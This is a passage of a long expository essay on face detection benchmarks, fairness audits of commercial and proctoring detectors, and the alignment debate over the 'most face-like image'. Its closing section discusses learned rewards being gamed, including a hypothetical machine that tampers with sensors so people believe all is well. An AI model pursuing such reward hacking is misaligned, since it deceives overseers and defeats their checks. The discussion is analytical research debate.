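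Yang and colleagues divided the benchmark into easy, medium and hard parts by how well a program called EdgeBox located the faces. EdgeBox proposes boxes likely to contain an object of any kind. With 8,000 boxes per photograph, it covered 92 percent of the easy faces, 76 percent of the medium ones and 34 percent of the hard ones. The hard faces are often difficult to locate because they are tiny.

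They then tested four detectors, including Viola-Jones, that had been trained on other data. None reached an average precision of 75 percent on the easy part or 30 percent on the hard part. Yet one of the four, a neural network called Faceness, found about 91 percent of the faces in FDDB. That figure is recall, not average precision, so the results are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large. The next table gives the best result among the four detectors for each kind of face.

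| Faces in WIDER FACE | Best average precision in 2015 |
|---|---|
| More than 300 pixels high, uncovered | Over 80% |
| 50 to 300 pixels high, uncovered | About 70% |
| 10 to 50 pixels high, uncovered | 12% at most |
| At least 30 pixels high, up to 30% covered | 26.5% |
| At least 30 pixels high, more than 30% covered | 14.4% |

These results are now out of date. *PyramidBox* (2018) reports that its detector had an average precision of 96.1 percent on the easy part, 95.0 percent on the medium part and 88.9 percent on the hard part. *CenterFace* (2019) reports 92.2, 91.1 and 78.2 percent for a faster detector.

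PyramidBox had an advantage over the four detectors of 2015 because its developers trained it on WIDER FACE. Its test photographs came from the same searches as its training photographs, so its 88.9 percent is a held-out score, like that of the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier. This advantage probably explains only a small part of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues retrained two of the older detectors on WIDER FACE, the detectors' scores rose by only about four to five points.

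Tests on a different collection are more informative. Jiang and Learned-Miller (2016), in *Face Detection with the Faster R-CNN*, trained a detector on WIDER FACE that outperformed all earlier detectors on two other collections, FDDB and IJB-A. This is good evidence that a detector can learn to find faces outside its training collection. However, going from WIDER FACE to FDDB is easier than the reverse, because WIDER FACE contains many more tiny and partly covered faces. A detector trained on LFW learns from clear, central faces and must then find faces that are harder to detect.

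### Blur, bad weather and darkness

Some collections focus on one difficulty. MAFA has 30,811 photographs with 39,485 masked faces, and DARK Face consists of photographs taken in poor light. The survey *Detect Faces Efficiently* (2021) lists both among the public test sets for face detection. Huang and colleagues describe such conditions as rare in LFW.

The Unconstrained Face Detection Dataset (UFDD) has 6,424 images with 10,895 marked faces, and covers rain, snow, haze, motion blur and poor focus. According to *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018), UFDD's creators thought that detectors could largely handle differences in size and pose but still fell short of what real use requires. *Improving Face Detection Performance with 3D-Rendered Synthetic Data* (2018) notes that the dataset also includes distractor images. These contain things that a detector might mistake for a human face,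 such as animal faces.

Distractors matter because Yang and colleagues removed all photographs without faces from WIDER FACE. Testing the Twitter study's detector on that dataset would not have measured how often the detector reports a face in photographs without faces.

### A test with consenting people in 81 countries and areas

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. These people agreed to this use, were paid, and gave their own age, pronouns and ancestry, whereas most face collections consist of photographs taken from the web without asking the people in them. The team collected the images in 81 countries and areas, and nearly 45 percent of the images come from Africa.

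Xiang and colleagues used the photographs to compare face detection across groups. They tested two popular detectors that were already several years old, RetinaFace (trained on WIDER FACE) and MTCNN (trained on a different collection). Both did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For smaller groups, the two detectors gave different results.

| Detector | Best group | Worst group |
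|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | "She", lightest skin type, Asian ancestry | "He", second-lightest skin type, African ancestry |
| MTCNN | "She", second-lightest skin type, African ancestry | "He", fourth-lightest skin type, European ancestry |

A team that tested only one of the detectors might wrongly conclude that all detectors have trouble with the same people. Some of the groups are also small, since the researchers included every group with at least ten people.

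For RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair was an important reason for the difference in detection between people who use "he" and people who use "she". Among those with no visible hair, people who use "he" were often bald, which made detection harder, while people who use "she" more often wore a head covering that left the outline of the face clear. Counting the men and women in the training data would not have revealed this.

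The lower recall that Xiang and colleagues found for bald people may mean that the detector misses their faces, or that it can't tell where the forehead ends and draws the box in the wrong place. Their measure can't distinguish these cases because it averages recall over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an overlap of 0.72 passes five of the ten, so the face counts as half found. The measure also ignores false alarms.

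In other respects the photographs are fairly easy. People tend to be near the camera and in the middle of the picture, and many of the detection and other systems that Xiang and colleagues tested did better on these photographs than on ones from the web. All the participants were adults, so the benchmark can't make up for LFW's poor coverage of babies and children.

### More varied data and harder non-faces

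Developers of real detectors have sometimes taken faces and non-faces from different collections, as the LFW/CIFAR-10 recipe does. Yang and colleagues point out that many trained on the AFLW collection, whose backgrounds are fairly plain, and took their non-faces from another, such as PASCAL VOC. The network can then learn the difference between the collections.

Developers can avoid this problem by using WIDER FACE, whose annotators marked every face they could recognise. This lets developers cut faces and non-faces from the same photographs, so a detector cannot tell the two apart by differences in camera, lighting or compression. AFLW is less suitable because many of its small or partly covered faces are unmarked, and a program that cut non-faces from its photographs would label some real faces as non-faces.

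Retraining the two older detectors on WIDER FACE also improved them slightly on other photographs. Recall on FDDB rose by 0.8 points to 91.78 percent for Faceness and by 1.4 points to 87.48 percent for the other detector. On WIDER FACE, a retrained detector had the best result for 56 of the 60 kinds of event. Some results got worse, however, such as the other detector's average precision on swimming photographs, which fell from 62.6 to 53.4 percent.

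A change in design helped more than the new data. Yang and colleagues also built a detector with four networks, each for a different range of face sizes, and trained it on WIDER FACE. Its average precision on the hard part was 8.5 points higher than the retrained Faceness detector's. More data can still help a more capable detector. *Face R-CNN* (2017) reports a further improvement on FDDB from adding a private collection to the WIDER FACE training data.

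Many developers also train on hard negatives, which are non-faces that a detector has wrongly accepted. Viola and Jones used them for the later stages of their cascade, and Yang and colleagues used them for their four networks. In *Face Detection using Deep Learning*, Sun, Wu and Hoi (2017) combined hard negatives with four other changes and got the best published result on FDDB at the time. That result doesn't show how much the hard negatives contributed, but they would probably help the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier because CIFAR-10 lacks so many everyday non-faces.

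Cutout is a form of augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. It covers a random square of each training picture so that the network can't rely on any one part. For one network in the CIFAR-10.1 study, Cutout added only 0.12 points on the original test set but about 1.5 points on the new pictures. Those 1.5 points are only about 30 of the 2,000 new pictures, so they are weak evidence of a gain that the old test missed. For another network, Cutout added about 1 point on the original test set and 2.2 points on the new pictures, close to what the straight line predicts for any improvement.

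### From artificial changes to natural ones

Developers can add noise, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations to existing photographs much more easily than they can collect new ones. It would be useful if networks that handle these artificial changes well also did better on new photographs.

Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on the new pictures. Its score fell almost exactly on the line for the other networks, so adversarial training gave it no extra protection against the natural shift. Such training might even do harm. The defended CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 87.5 percent on unaltered images, and the line predicts that a model with that score would get about 75 percent on CIFAR-10.1.

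In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They asked whether a model does better on new photographs than its ordinary test score predicts. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that scores 95 percent on the original test would be expected to score about 88 percent on the new one, so a score of 91 would put it three points ahead. They found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over to natural ones only slightly or not at all. The main thing that helped was training on larger and more varied collections, which narrowed the gap between original and new test scores in several cases but left most of it.

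Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found a stronger connection. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), they reported that some kinds of augmentation do help with real changes, including real blur. The two results are compatible, since the first describes what usually happens and the second concerns particular methods and changes. Training on artificially blurred pictures could plausibly help with blurred photographs but not with an unfamiliar pose.

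CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, stayed unusually accurate on new kinds of photographs. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran experiments that changed the amount and variety of the training data, the use of captions and the training method, and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

All of these experiments tested classifiers of ordinary objects, and face detectors might behave differently. A team could check by darkening the photographs in WIDER FACE with software and testing ten or more detectors on them and on DARK Face, which contains photographs taken in real darkness. If the detectors that lose the least accuracy on the darkened photographs also lose the least on DARK Face, the software test is a useful substitute. It may not be, because photographs taken in the dark are also grainy and blurred, and software that only lowers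 the brightness doesn't reproduce these effects.

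## Audits of face detectors in commercial use

Companies that sell face detection usually keep the network and its training data secret. Outsiders can still audit a product by sending it images and recording its outputs. Most audits have counted missed faces. Several found that a product misses some groups of people more often than others, but none could trace those misses to the training data.

### Noise, blur and dim light

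In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues compared three commercial detectors, sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with three academic detectors that were among the best on WIDER FACE. They collected 66,662 photographs from four existing collections and made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage (such as grain, blur, fog and heavy compression) at five strengths. Including the originals, they had 5,066,312 images.

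The collections do not mark where the faces are, so Dooley and colleagues treated whatever a detector found in the original photograph as correct and measured how much its output changed on the damaged copies. This isolates the effect of the damage but ignores any face the detector missed in the original, so a detector that found no children would not score worse for it.

*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021), an earlier version of the study, covers only the commercial detectors and reports error rates that are easier to interpret. It counts an error whenever a detector finds a different number of faces in a damaged copy of an image than in the original.

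| Groups compared | Collection | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and dim lighting | Casual Conversations | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Lighter and darker skin | Casual Conversations | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| Women and men | Casual Conversations | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Women and men | Adience | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Feminine and masculine appearance | MIAP | 13.7% | 15.4% |

Lighting explains part of the difference between skin types. The image counts in the 2022 paper show that about 36 percent of the photographs of people with darker skin were dim, compared with 21 percent for lighter skin. If dim light raises the error rate equally for everyone, this alone would account for about 0.7 of the 1.2 percentage point gap in the table. A smaller difference remains when lighting is the same, with the odds of an error 9 percent higher for darker skin in bright photographs and 3 percent higher in dim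 ones.

In the 2022 comparison, all six detectors were less stable on darker skin, and the oldest people had the worst results in every collection that the team analysed by age group. Of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, 19 were worse for people who looked masculine and four for people who looked feminine. This surprised the researchers, because earlier audits of face recognition had found more errors for women. They suggest that hair may contribute by making the head look larger, but they had no data to test this. Xiang and colleagues also found that two detectors did better on people who use "she", and they traced much of the difference in one detector to visible hair.

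As a group, the commercial detectors changed their output less than the academic ones, though MogFace, an academic detector, beat all three commercial products on one collection. The gaps between groups of people were no smaller in the commercial products. Dooley and colleagues found this striking because the companies are rich and the academic detectors had no measures to make them fairer. The researchers did not know what data the companies had trained on and did not look for causes. Neither version of the study reports a reply from the three companies.

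### Searching for missed faces

If a detector misses one face in a hundred, an auditor who tests it on random photographs wastes most of the effort on faces it detects. In *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation*, McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor (2018) instead tested detectors from Microsoft, Face++, Google and IBM on simulated faces whose skin tone and wrinkles they could adjust.

Their program used Bayesian optimisation, a way of choosing each new test in light of the earlier ones:

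1. It generates a face and sends it to the detector.
2. It records whether the detector found the face and updates its estimate of how likely each combination of settings is to cause a miss.
3. It picks the next settings, either close to known misses or in a range it has hardly tried.

The search needed fewer images than random sampling to find failures. It resembles the searches for synthetic fooling images, but every picture shows a recognisable face, and the program looks for those that the detector rejects.

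In 2019 McDuff and other colleagues tried the same idea with more realistic portraits. They trained an image generator on celebrity photographs so that they could request a man or a woman from one of four groups, then tested services from IBM and SightEngine on the faces it generated. The table shows the share of these faces that each service missed.

| Service | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
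|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 16.9% | 7.63% | 3.96% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 2.27% |
| SightEngine | 0% | 0% | 0.53% | 0% | 0.21% | 0% |

In detection, only IBM's service failed more often on African and South Asian faces. The team wrote that both services failed more often on these faces, but SightEngine missed so few faces overall that the differences between groups mean little.

Poorly drawn faces probably don't explain IBM's results, because crowd workers found a face in every one of the 400 generated images they checked and rated the quality about equally across the groups. But the percentages don't estimate how often IBM's customers would have seen a miss, since the pictures were artificial and the guided search favored images likely to fail. With the same number of images, it found almost 50 percent more failures in IBM's service than random sampling did, counting both missed faces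 and wrong gender guesses. The companies' training data were unknown in this audit too.

Studies of gender classification sometimes exclude images in which the service found no face. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, a 2020 study of image generators, Face++ and Microsoft's service failed to find a face in about 0.5 percent of generated portraits. The researchers left those portraits out when they calculated gender accuracy. Excluding so few hardly matters, but if a service missed 17 percent of the faces in one group, its published accuracy for that group would cover only the other 83 percent.

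### Proctorio and an open-source detector

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities used software that monitors students through their webcams during exams. The software checks that a face is present, and Black students complained that it often failed to find theirs. VICE's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* describes how Lucy Satheesan, a student whose college used one such product, Proctorio, investigated these complaints in 2021.

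Satheesan examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension. Its face-detection files had the same names as files from OpenCV, a free software library, and gave identical results on the same faces. A security researcher whom VICE consulted reproduced the analysis. Satheesan then ran the OpenCV models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection designed to represent several ethnic groups.

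| Label in FairFace | Images in which the models found no face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latino | 33% |

The gap in detection rates between Black and white faces is too large to be due to chance. Even with only 1,000 images per group, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. In at least one photograph, the models detected a white woman's face but missed the face of a Black woman beside her in nearly the same pose.

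Proctorio's spokesperson told VICE that the public reports didn't fully capture how its technology worked, but did not answer directly when asked whether it used OpenCV's models. In a later blog post, *Setting the Record Straight*, the company said it had chosen OpenCV about ten years earlier for its Haar features, the pairs of light and dark rectangles that the Viola-Jones detector uses. The extension contained OpenCV's default models alongside Proctorio's own, which the company says it trained on webcam images split equally by perceived gender, skin tone and age. The post doesn't identify the data sets. It says that outsiders had tested outdated models or "honeytrap" (decoy) files, which Proctorio has since removed from the extension.

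In a second post, also titled *Setting the Record Straight*, Proctorio criticises the choice of FairFace. It says the collection includes children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, and that none of the pictures come from a webcam. The company says outside auditors have checked its product since 2019 and "found no measurable bias". It offers the auditors' reports to current and prospective partners.

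The objection to FairFace is reasonable for the overall miss rates, since a detector that misses 40 percent of white faces in varied photographs would probably miss far fewer when people sit facing a laptop. It is weaker for the gap between groups, because difficult pictures would explain that gap only if they were more common among the Black faces. That is possible, and webcam recordings of people in the same pose and light would settle the question.

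It is harder to determine whether Proctorio ran the tested models during exams. Both posts carry a note that the company updated them in October 2023, and the statement that the tested models are not those in use "today" does not establish which models were used in 2020 and 2021. The results for OpenCV's models hold whether or not Proctorio used those models in exams.

OpenCV's models found no face in 33 to 57 percent of the FairFace images, depending on the group. LFW would be a misleading test of these models because it contains only faces that OpenCV's implementation of Viola-Jones had already found.

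In a 2022 study of real exams, Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that monitoring software flagged students with darker skin for instructor review more often than others, and women with the darkest skin most often. This is evidence of unequal treatment by the complete product, but weaker evidence about face detection, since such software can also flag a student for looking away or leaving the picture. The pattern also differs from the detector audits, where men usually had worse results.

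### Robin Pocornie's complaint

One complaint about Proctorio led to a formal ruling. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, had trouble getting into her online exams because the software did not recognise her face. She suspected her skin colour was the reason. The university denied this and said other students had login problems too.

Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which in December 2022 found enough grounds to suspect discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to refute it. Erasmus Magazine reported in *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) that the university had not provided average login times for other students, and that the outside investigation Proctorio had commissioned was not public. The Institute's decisions are not binding, and it can't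 impose fines or award damages.

The Institute issued its final ruling in October 2023. According to *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, in the university's newspaper Ad Valvas, the Institute accepted that Pocornie's login problems had causes unrelated to her skin colour, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. It did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had to act quickly in the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. But it attributed the university's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint to racial discrimination.

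VU Amsterdam's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the second finding more mildly, as a failure to handle the complaint with enough care. The university apologised, promised to review its complaints procedures and said it would reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had analysed the university's statistical evidence at the request of an organisation that supported Pocornie. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the group says that a professor at the university wrote this evidence and that the evidence did not prove there was no discrimination. The group also criticises the Institute for considering Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining how the software works in general.

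A detector can clearly work worse for one group even when no one can tell whether that disparity caused a particular failure. Suppose a detector fails in 10 percent of logins by light-skinned students and 20 percent of logins by dark-skinned students. Half of the dark-skinned students' failures would have occurred even at the lower rate, and a single failed login doesn't show which half it belongs to. On Satheesan's figures, the excess over the lower rate is 17 of every 57 missed Black faces, or about 30 percent.

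The causes the Institute accepted also leave some doubt about the detector. Proctorio says it processes the images on the student's computer, so a poor connection could interrupt a login but shouldn't affect whether the software finds a face. Glasses could affect detection, but the detector would still have failed on an ordinary face. The ruling is therefore poor evidence either that the detector worked equally well for everyone or that skin colour caused Pocornie's problems.

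### Age checks that accepted a game character

Some websites estimate a visitor's age from a webcam picture. In July 2025, when such checks became common in Britain under the Online Safety Act, users of the chat service Discord passed its check by showing the camera a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Players can change the character's expression in the game's photo mode, which helped when the check required a movement.

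An age check involves several decisions, so the face detector may not be the part that accepted the synthetic image. The table lists three decisions that such a system typically makes. A supplier may use one network for all three or handle them separately.

| Decision | Correct answer for a realistic game character |
|---|---|
| Does the picture show a face? | Yes |
| Is a live person in front of the camera? | No |
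| Does the face look like an adult's? | Yes |

A pass means that the whole chain accepted the image, not that the detector made a mistake. In this case the detector may have been right, because the character is a detailed model of a man's face and people see a face too. The chain's clear error was to treat the picture as a live person.

An image without a visible face would be better evidence against a detector. If an abstract pattern passed the same check, any face detector in the chain must have accepted it. If the pattern was rejected, the detector might still have accepted it and a later step refused it. Outsiders would need the result of each step to tell, and Discord's users saw only the final one. There appears to be no public account of the data used to train the networks behind this check, or of what its supplier changed afterwards.

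### Why outside audits leave so much open

Even a careful audit can rarely explain why a detector fails. If a service misses older people more often, its training data may contain too few of them, but wrinkles, glasses or the quality of the photographs could also be responsible. To test the first explanation, someone has to add older faces to the training data, retrain the network and compare the results. Anyone can attempt this with an academic detector whose code and data are public, but only the company can do it with a commercial one.

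Audit results may also stop applying when a company updates its detector. Dooley and colleagues tested detectors from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but only Microsoft stated when it had released its detector, in February 2021. Microsoft also let customers choose between three named versions, so another team could request the same one while it remained available. The results for Amazon and Google apply to whatever those companies were running in mid-2021 and are weak evidence about their services in late 2026.

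Companies make some updates in response to audits. Dooley and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a follow-up to a 2018 audit of gender classification. The follow-up found that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, had all updated their services within a year. An auditor can catch unannounced changes by sending the same private set of images every month. Different results probably mean that the product has changed.

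The choice of people and pictures matters as much as the product. Complaints come mainly from those for whom the software failed, and a video of someone fooling an age check doesn't show how many attempts it took. Small samples also hide real differences. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of faces in one group and 2 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor needs about

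7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

faces from each group. The factor 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of success. For combinations such as women over 65 with dark skin, few collections have that many. Casual Conversations, for example, supplied Dooley and colleagues with 647 photographs of such women.

An audit also can't show that a product scored well on a standard test and then failed in use unless both results come from the same version. Both results exist for the academic detectors in the 2022 comparison, because the researchers chose them for their scores on WIDER FACE. The three commercial services have no matching scores. An auditor could test them on the WIDER FACE photographs, but those have been public for years and the companies may have trained on them, so a fair comparison would also need newly taken photographs.

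Audits have paid much less attention to false alarms than to missed faces. Satheesan's test and McDuff's experiments used pictures of faces, so they could not measure how often a product mistakes other things for faces. Dooley and colleagues' method counts extra detections on damaged copies of a photograph, but it treats any false alarm in the original as correct.

Testing for false alarms would not be expensive. Microsoft's service cost Dooley and colleagues $4,270.58 for about 5.07 million images, or roughly $840 per million. At that price, testing the 3.7 million non-faces needed to establish a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would cost about $3,100. Finding that many varied pictures and making sure none contains a face would be harder.

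## The most face-like image as an argument about AI alignment

Face models also come up in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. One side argues that networks have learned very well what faces look like, so they might learn human values equally well. The other replies that the image a network scores as most face-like doesn't look like a face. The debate began with a proposal to train machines on smiles.

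### Smiles as a measure of happiness

In 2001 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin suggested a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Developers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their reward. He argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* that a fixed set of laws could not control such machines. His outline *What is This Thing Called Love?* adds that a machine should value each person's happiness separately, because a reward for average happiness could encourage it to kill unhappy people.

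Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. If it did, a machine far more capable than people might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser that outperformed people and would not make this mistake. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face. He wrote that even simple networks can learn the difference.

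Yudkowsky (2006) answered that distinguishing two images is easier than classifying them as someone intended. A program can tell a smiley from a photograph by comparing their pixels. To show why classification is harder, he made up a training set with three smiles as positive examples and six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car as negative ones. The LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier has almost the same design, as CIFAR-10 has classes for all four kinds of negative example. The rule "human smiles" fits Yudkowsky's training set, but so does "human smiles and smiley faces", because none of the negative examples is a smiley face. CIFAR-10 leaves them out too, as its labellers were told to reject cartoons and line drawings.

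In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counted the possible rules for sorting images into positive and negative. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining rules, so a million labelled images still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). Which rule a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others. The count proves that the data alone don't determine the rule, but not that networks usually learn a bad one, since nearly all of these rules are arbitrary divisions that no real network would learn.

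The essay also tells a well-known story about an army network that learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks. Yudkowsky says he never found the original source and that the story may not be true. The chest X-ray experiments by DeGrave and colleagues are much better evidence for the same point.

Developers could add smiley faces to the negative examples, but they would also have to add every other odd case, ideally before the machine found it. Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning from whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then produce tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

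He separately objected that, even with a perfect recogniser of human smiles, a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser would correctly identify them as smiles, but they would no longer indicate happiness. In a later version of the smiley-face argument, published in Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), early tests would look reassuring because a machine of modest ability would make people smile in ordinary ways, and only a more capable one would find other ways.

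### Grace's argument from generated faces

By 2022, networks could generate photographs of people who did not exist. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used such images to question Yudkowsky's claim that human values are "fragile", meaning that leaving one component out of a description of them could ruin the result. For example, a machine that valued pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

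Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She showed eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, not selected for quality, and all of them looked normal, though she had once seen a face there made of neon green goo. She compared forgetting boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. A network that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to omit a whole component, and small errors may be harmless.

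Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was not persuaded. He replied on Twitter that he would take notice when the supposedly most face-like image looked human. He then explained that an AI may know what a face is and still produce something quite unlike a human face when asked for the most face-like thing possible. He called this one of many objections. Another was whether anyone could get an AI to aim at a human concept at all.

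### Typical samples and highest scores

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein developed the objection in a longer response to Grace. They agreed that some small errors are harmless and gave a mathematical condition for this. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of an outcome *s*, and *V*(*s*) the value that a machine has learned to assign to it. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the machine picks the outcome *v* that it rates highest, and the best outcome is really *u*, then

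*U*(*v*) ≥ *V*(*v*) − ε ≥ *V*(*u*) − ε ≥ *U*(*u*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the machine rated *v* at least as highly as *u*. The choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard the machine searches.

Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error, in which the learned values are nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. In their main example, a machine tampers with every sensor so that people believe all is well. People judging by the sensors would rate the outcome highly, and so would a machine trained on their ratings.

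A hypothetical example shows why rare errors matter more when searching for images than when generating them. Suppose one in every million candidate images is a non-face that a detector scores above every real face. A program generates images at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Images generated | Chance that the program keeps a non-face |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
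| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. An ordinary test would probably never reveal the problem, because it resembles the first row.

The website in Grace's example used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. After training, the website needs only the generator, which produces faces like those in the photographs. Jenner and Treutlein argued that resembling the training examples is not enough when people want a machine to do better than any example it was trained on. The obvious method would be to search for whatever the discriminator scores highest, but they said that such a search does not produce a face.

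### Replies in defence of the face example

Several people defended Grace's comparison in the online discussions that followed. One pointed out that modern image generators don't maximise a face score. A diffusion model, for instance, starts with noise and removes it step by step until a realistic picture remains. More computing time doesn't push it towards strange, high-scoring pictures. Another commenter took "most face-like" to mean the face a generator produces from the most probable values of its random starting numbers. Those values are all zero, and they produce a normal face.

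Critics answered that people rarely want the most probable example from a capable machine. Someone who asks for an excellent essay wants one that scores highly for quality, not a typical one. Soares's objection is about machines that search for high scores, so a generator whose typical output is an ordinary face doesn't refute it.

The defenders then proposed a compromise: a diffusion model generates plans instead of pictures, and a second network steers it towards plans with high scores. Stronger steering raises the plans' scores but makes them less realistic. The commenter who suggested this thought that an unrealistic plan would usually just fail. The more dangerous error would be a realistic plan for the wrong thing, like a lifelike picture of a corpse in response to a request for a happy person.

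Another defender questioned whether alignment requires a score that can withstand unlimited search. Grace had claimed only that learned models don't omit important components, and that seems true even though robust classifiers are hard to build. Developers could keep retraining the scoring network as the generator improves. Retraining would help with errors that people notice, but would do little in the sensor example, where people themselves give the wrong labels.

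Ege Erdil, who said he was less worried about AI than Grace was, still found her argument unconvincing. He replied that developers avoid maximising a discriminator's score because they know it produces unrealistic images. A machine that only imitates people avoids this problem but is limited to plans that people would think of.

Erdil also argued that good average performance is enough for generating faces but not for powerful machines. If a website generates one monstrous face in a quadrillion, nobody is harmed and the developers can correct the network. A machine that makes important decisions might cause a disaster with its first serious mistake. In a conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who had a higher opinion of Grace's argument, Erdil also agreed that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face but often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well.

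### Whether the highest-scoring image must look wrong

Soares, Jenner and Treutlein take it as fact that the most face-like image looks strange. The searches described earlier mostly support them for ordinary detectors, though a few runs produced recognisable faces. None of those searches used the discriminator from a face generator, which learns a different task and might respond differently. One participant in the online discussion predicted that the discriminator's highest-scoring image would also look inhuman, but said they had not tried it. A search also may not find the highest-scoring image, only one that scores high.

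The result depends on how developers trained the network. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier for each data set and changed the pixels to raise the score for a chosen class. This was enough to generate recognisable pictures, fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images and turn one kind of object into another. Each classifier had learned only to classify and had no separate generator.

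*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes how raising a class score on an adversarially trained classifier adds features that people associate with the class, whereas on an ordinary classifier it produces changes that people can't see or make sense of. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions one conjectured explanation, that adversarial training keeps the changes closer to the range of natural images.

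So a high-scoring image doesn't have to look meaningless. But the experiment used general image classifiers, and although it produced recognisable pictures, a longer or different search might still find strange ones. Attacks still fooled even the best defended networks in Bunzel's comparison.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses a more demanding test by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who checked whether changes that fool a robust network also affect people. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this scale, and they limited their changes to 30. They showed the altered pictures to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Changes that altered the networks' answers also altered people's, while random changes of the same size had no effect. On these pictures, at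 least, the networks and the people were responding to similar features.

The same essay describes a simple but less encouraging experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. But the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, so it still assigned some points on one sphere to the other. These points were so rare that random testing had missed them, but a deliberate search could find them.

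In 2018, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether such errors would go away. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that they misclassify and that a powerful intelligence could find. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would work with a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the result with human viewers as a sign that Christiano may be right.

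Defending an image classifier is less like aligning a general AI than the title of Stanislav Fort's 2024 essay, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, suggests. Researchers who defend a classifier choose in advance how much an attacker may change an image, and they can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a cat. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that neither condition holds for a machine that can change anything in the world, and that people's judgements of unfamiliar situations may be unreliable.

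### Knowing, scoring and acting

The participants often misunderstood each other because they were discussing three different claims: that a network can represent a concept such as "face" or "happiness", that its score for the concept stays accurate under a strong search for high-scoring inputs, and that a machine will act on the concept.

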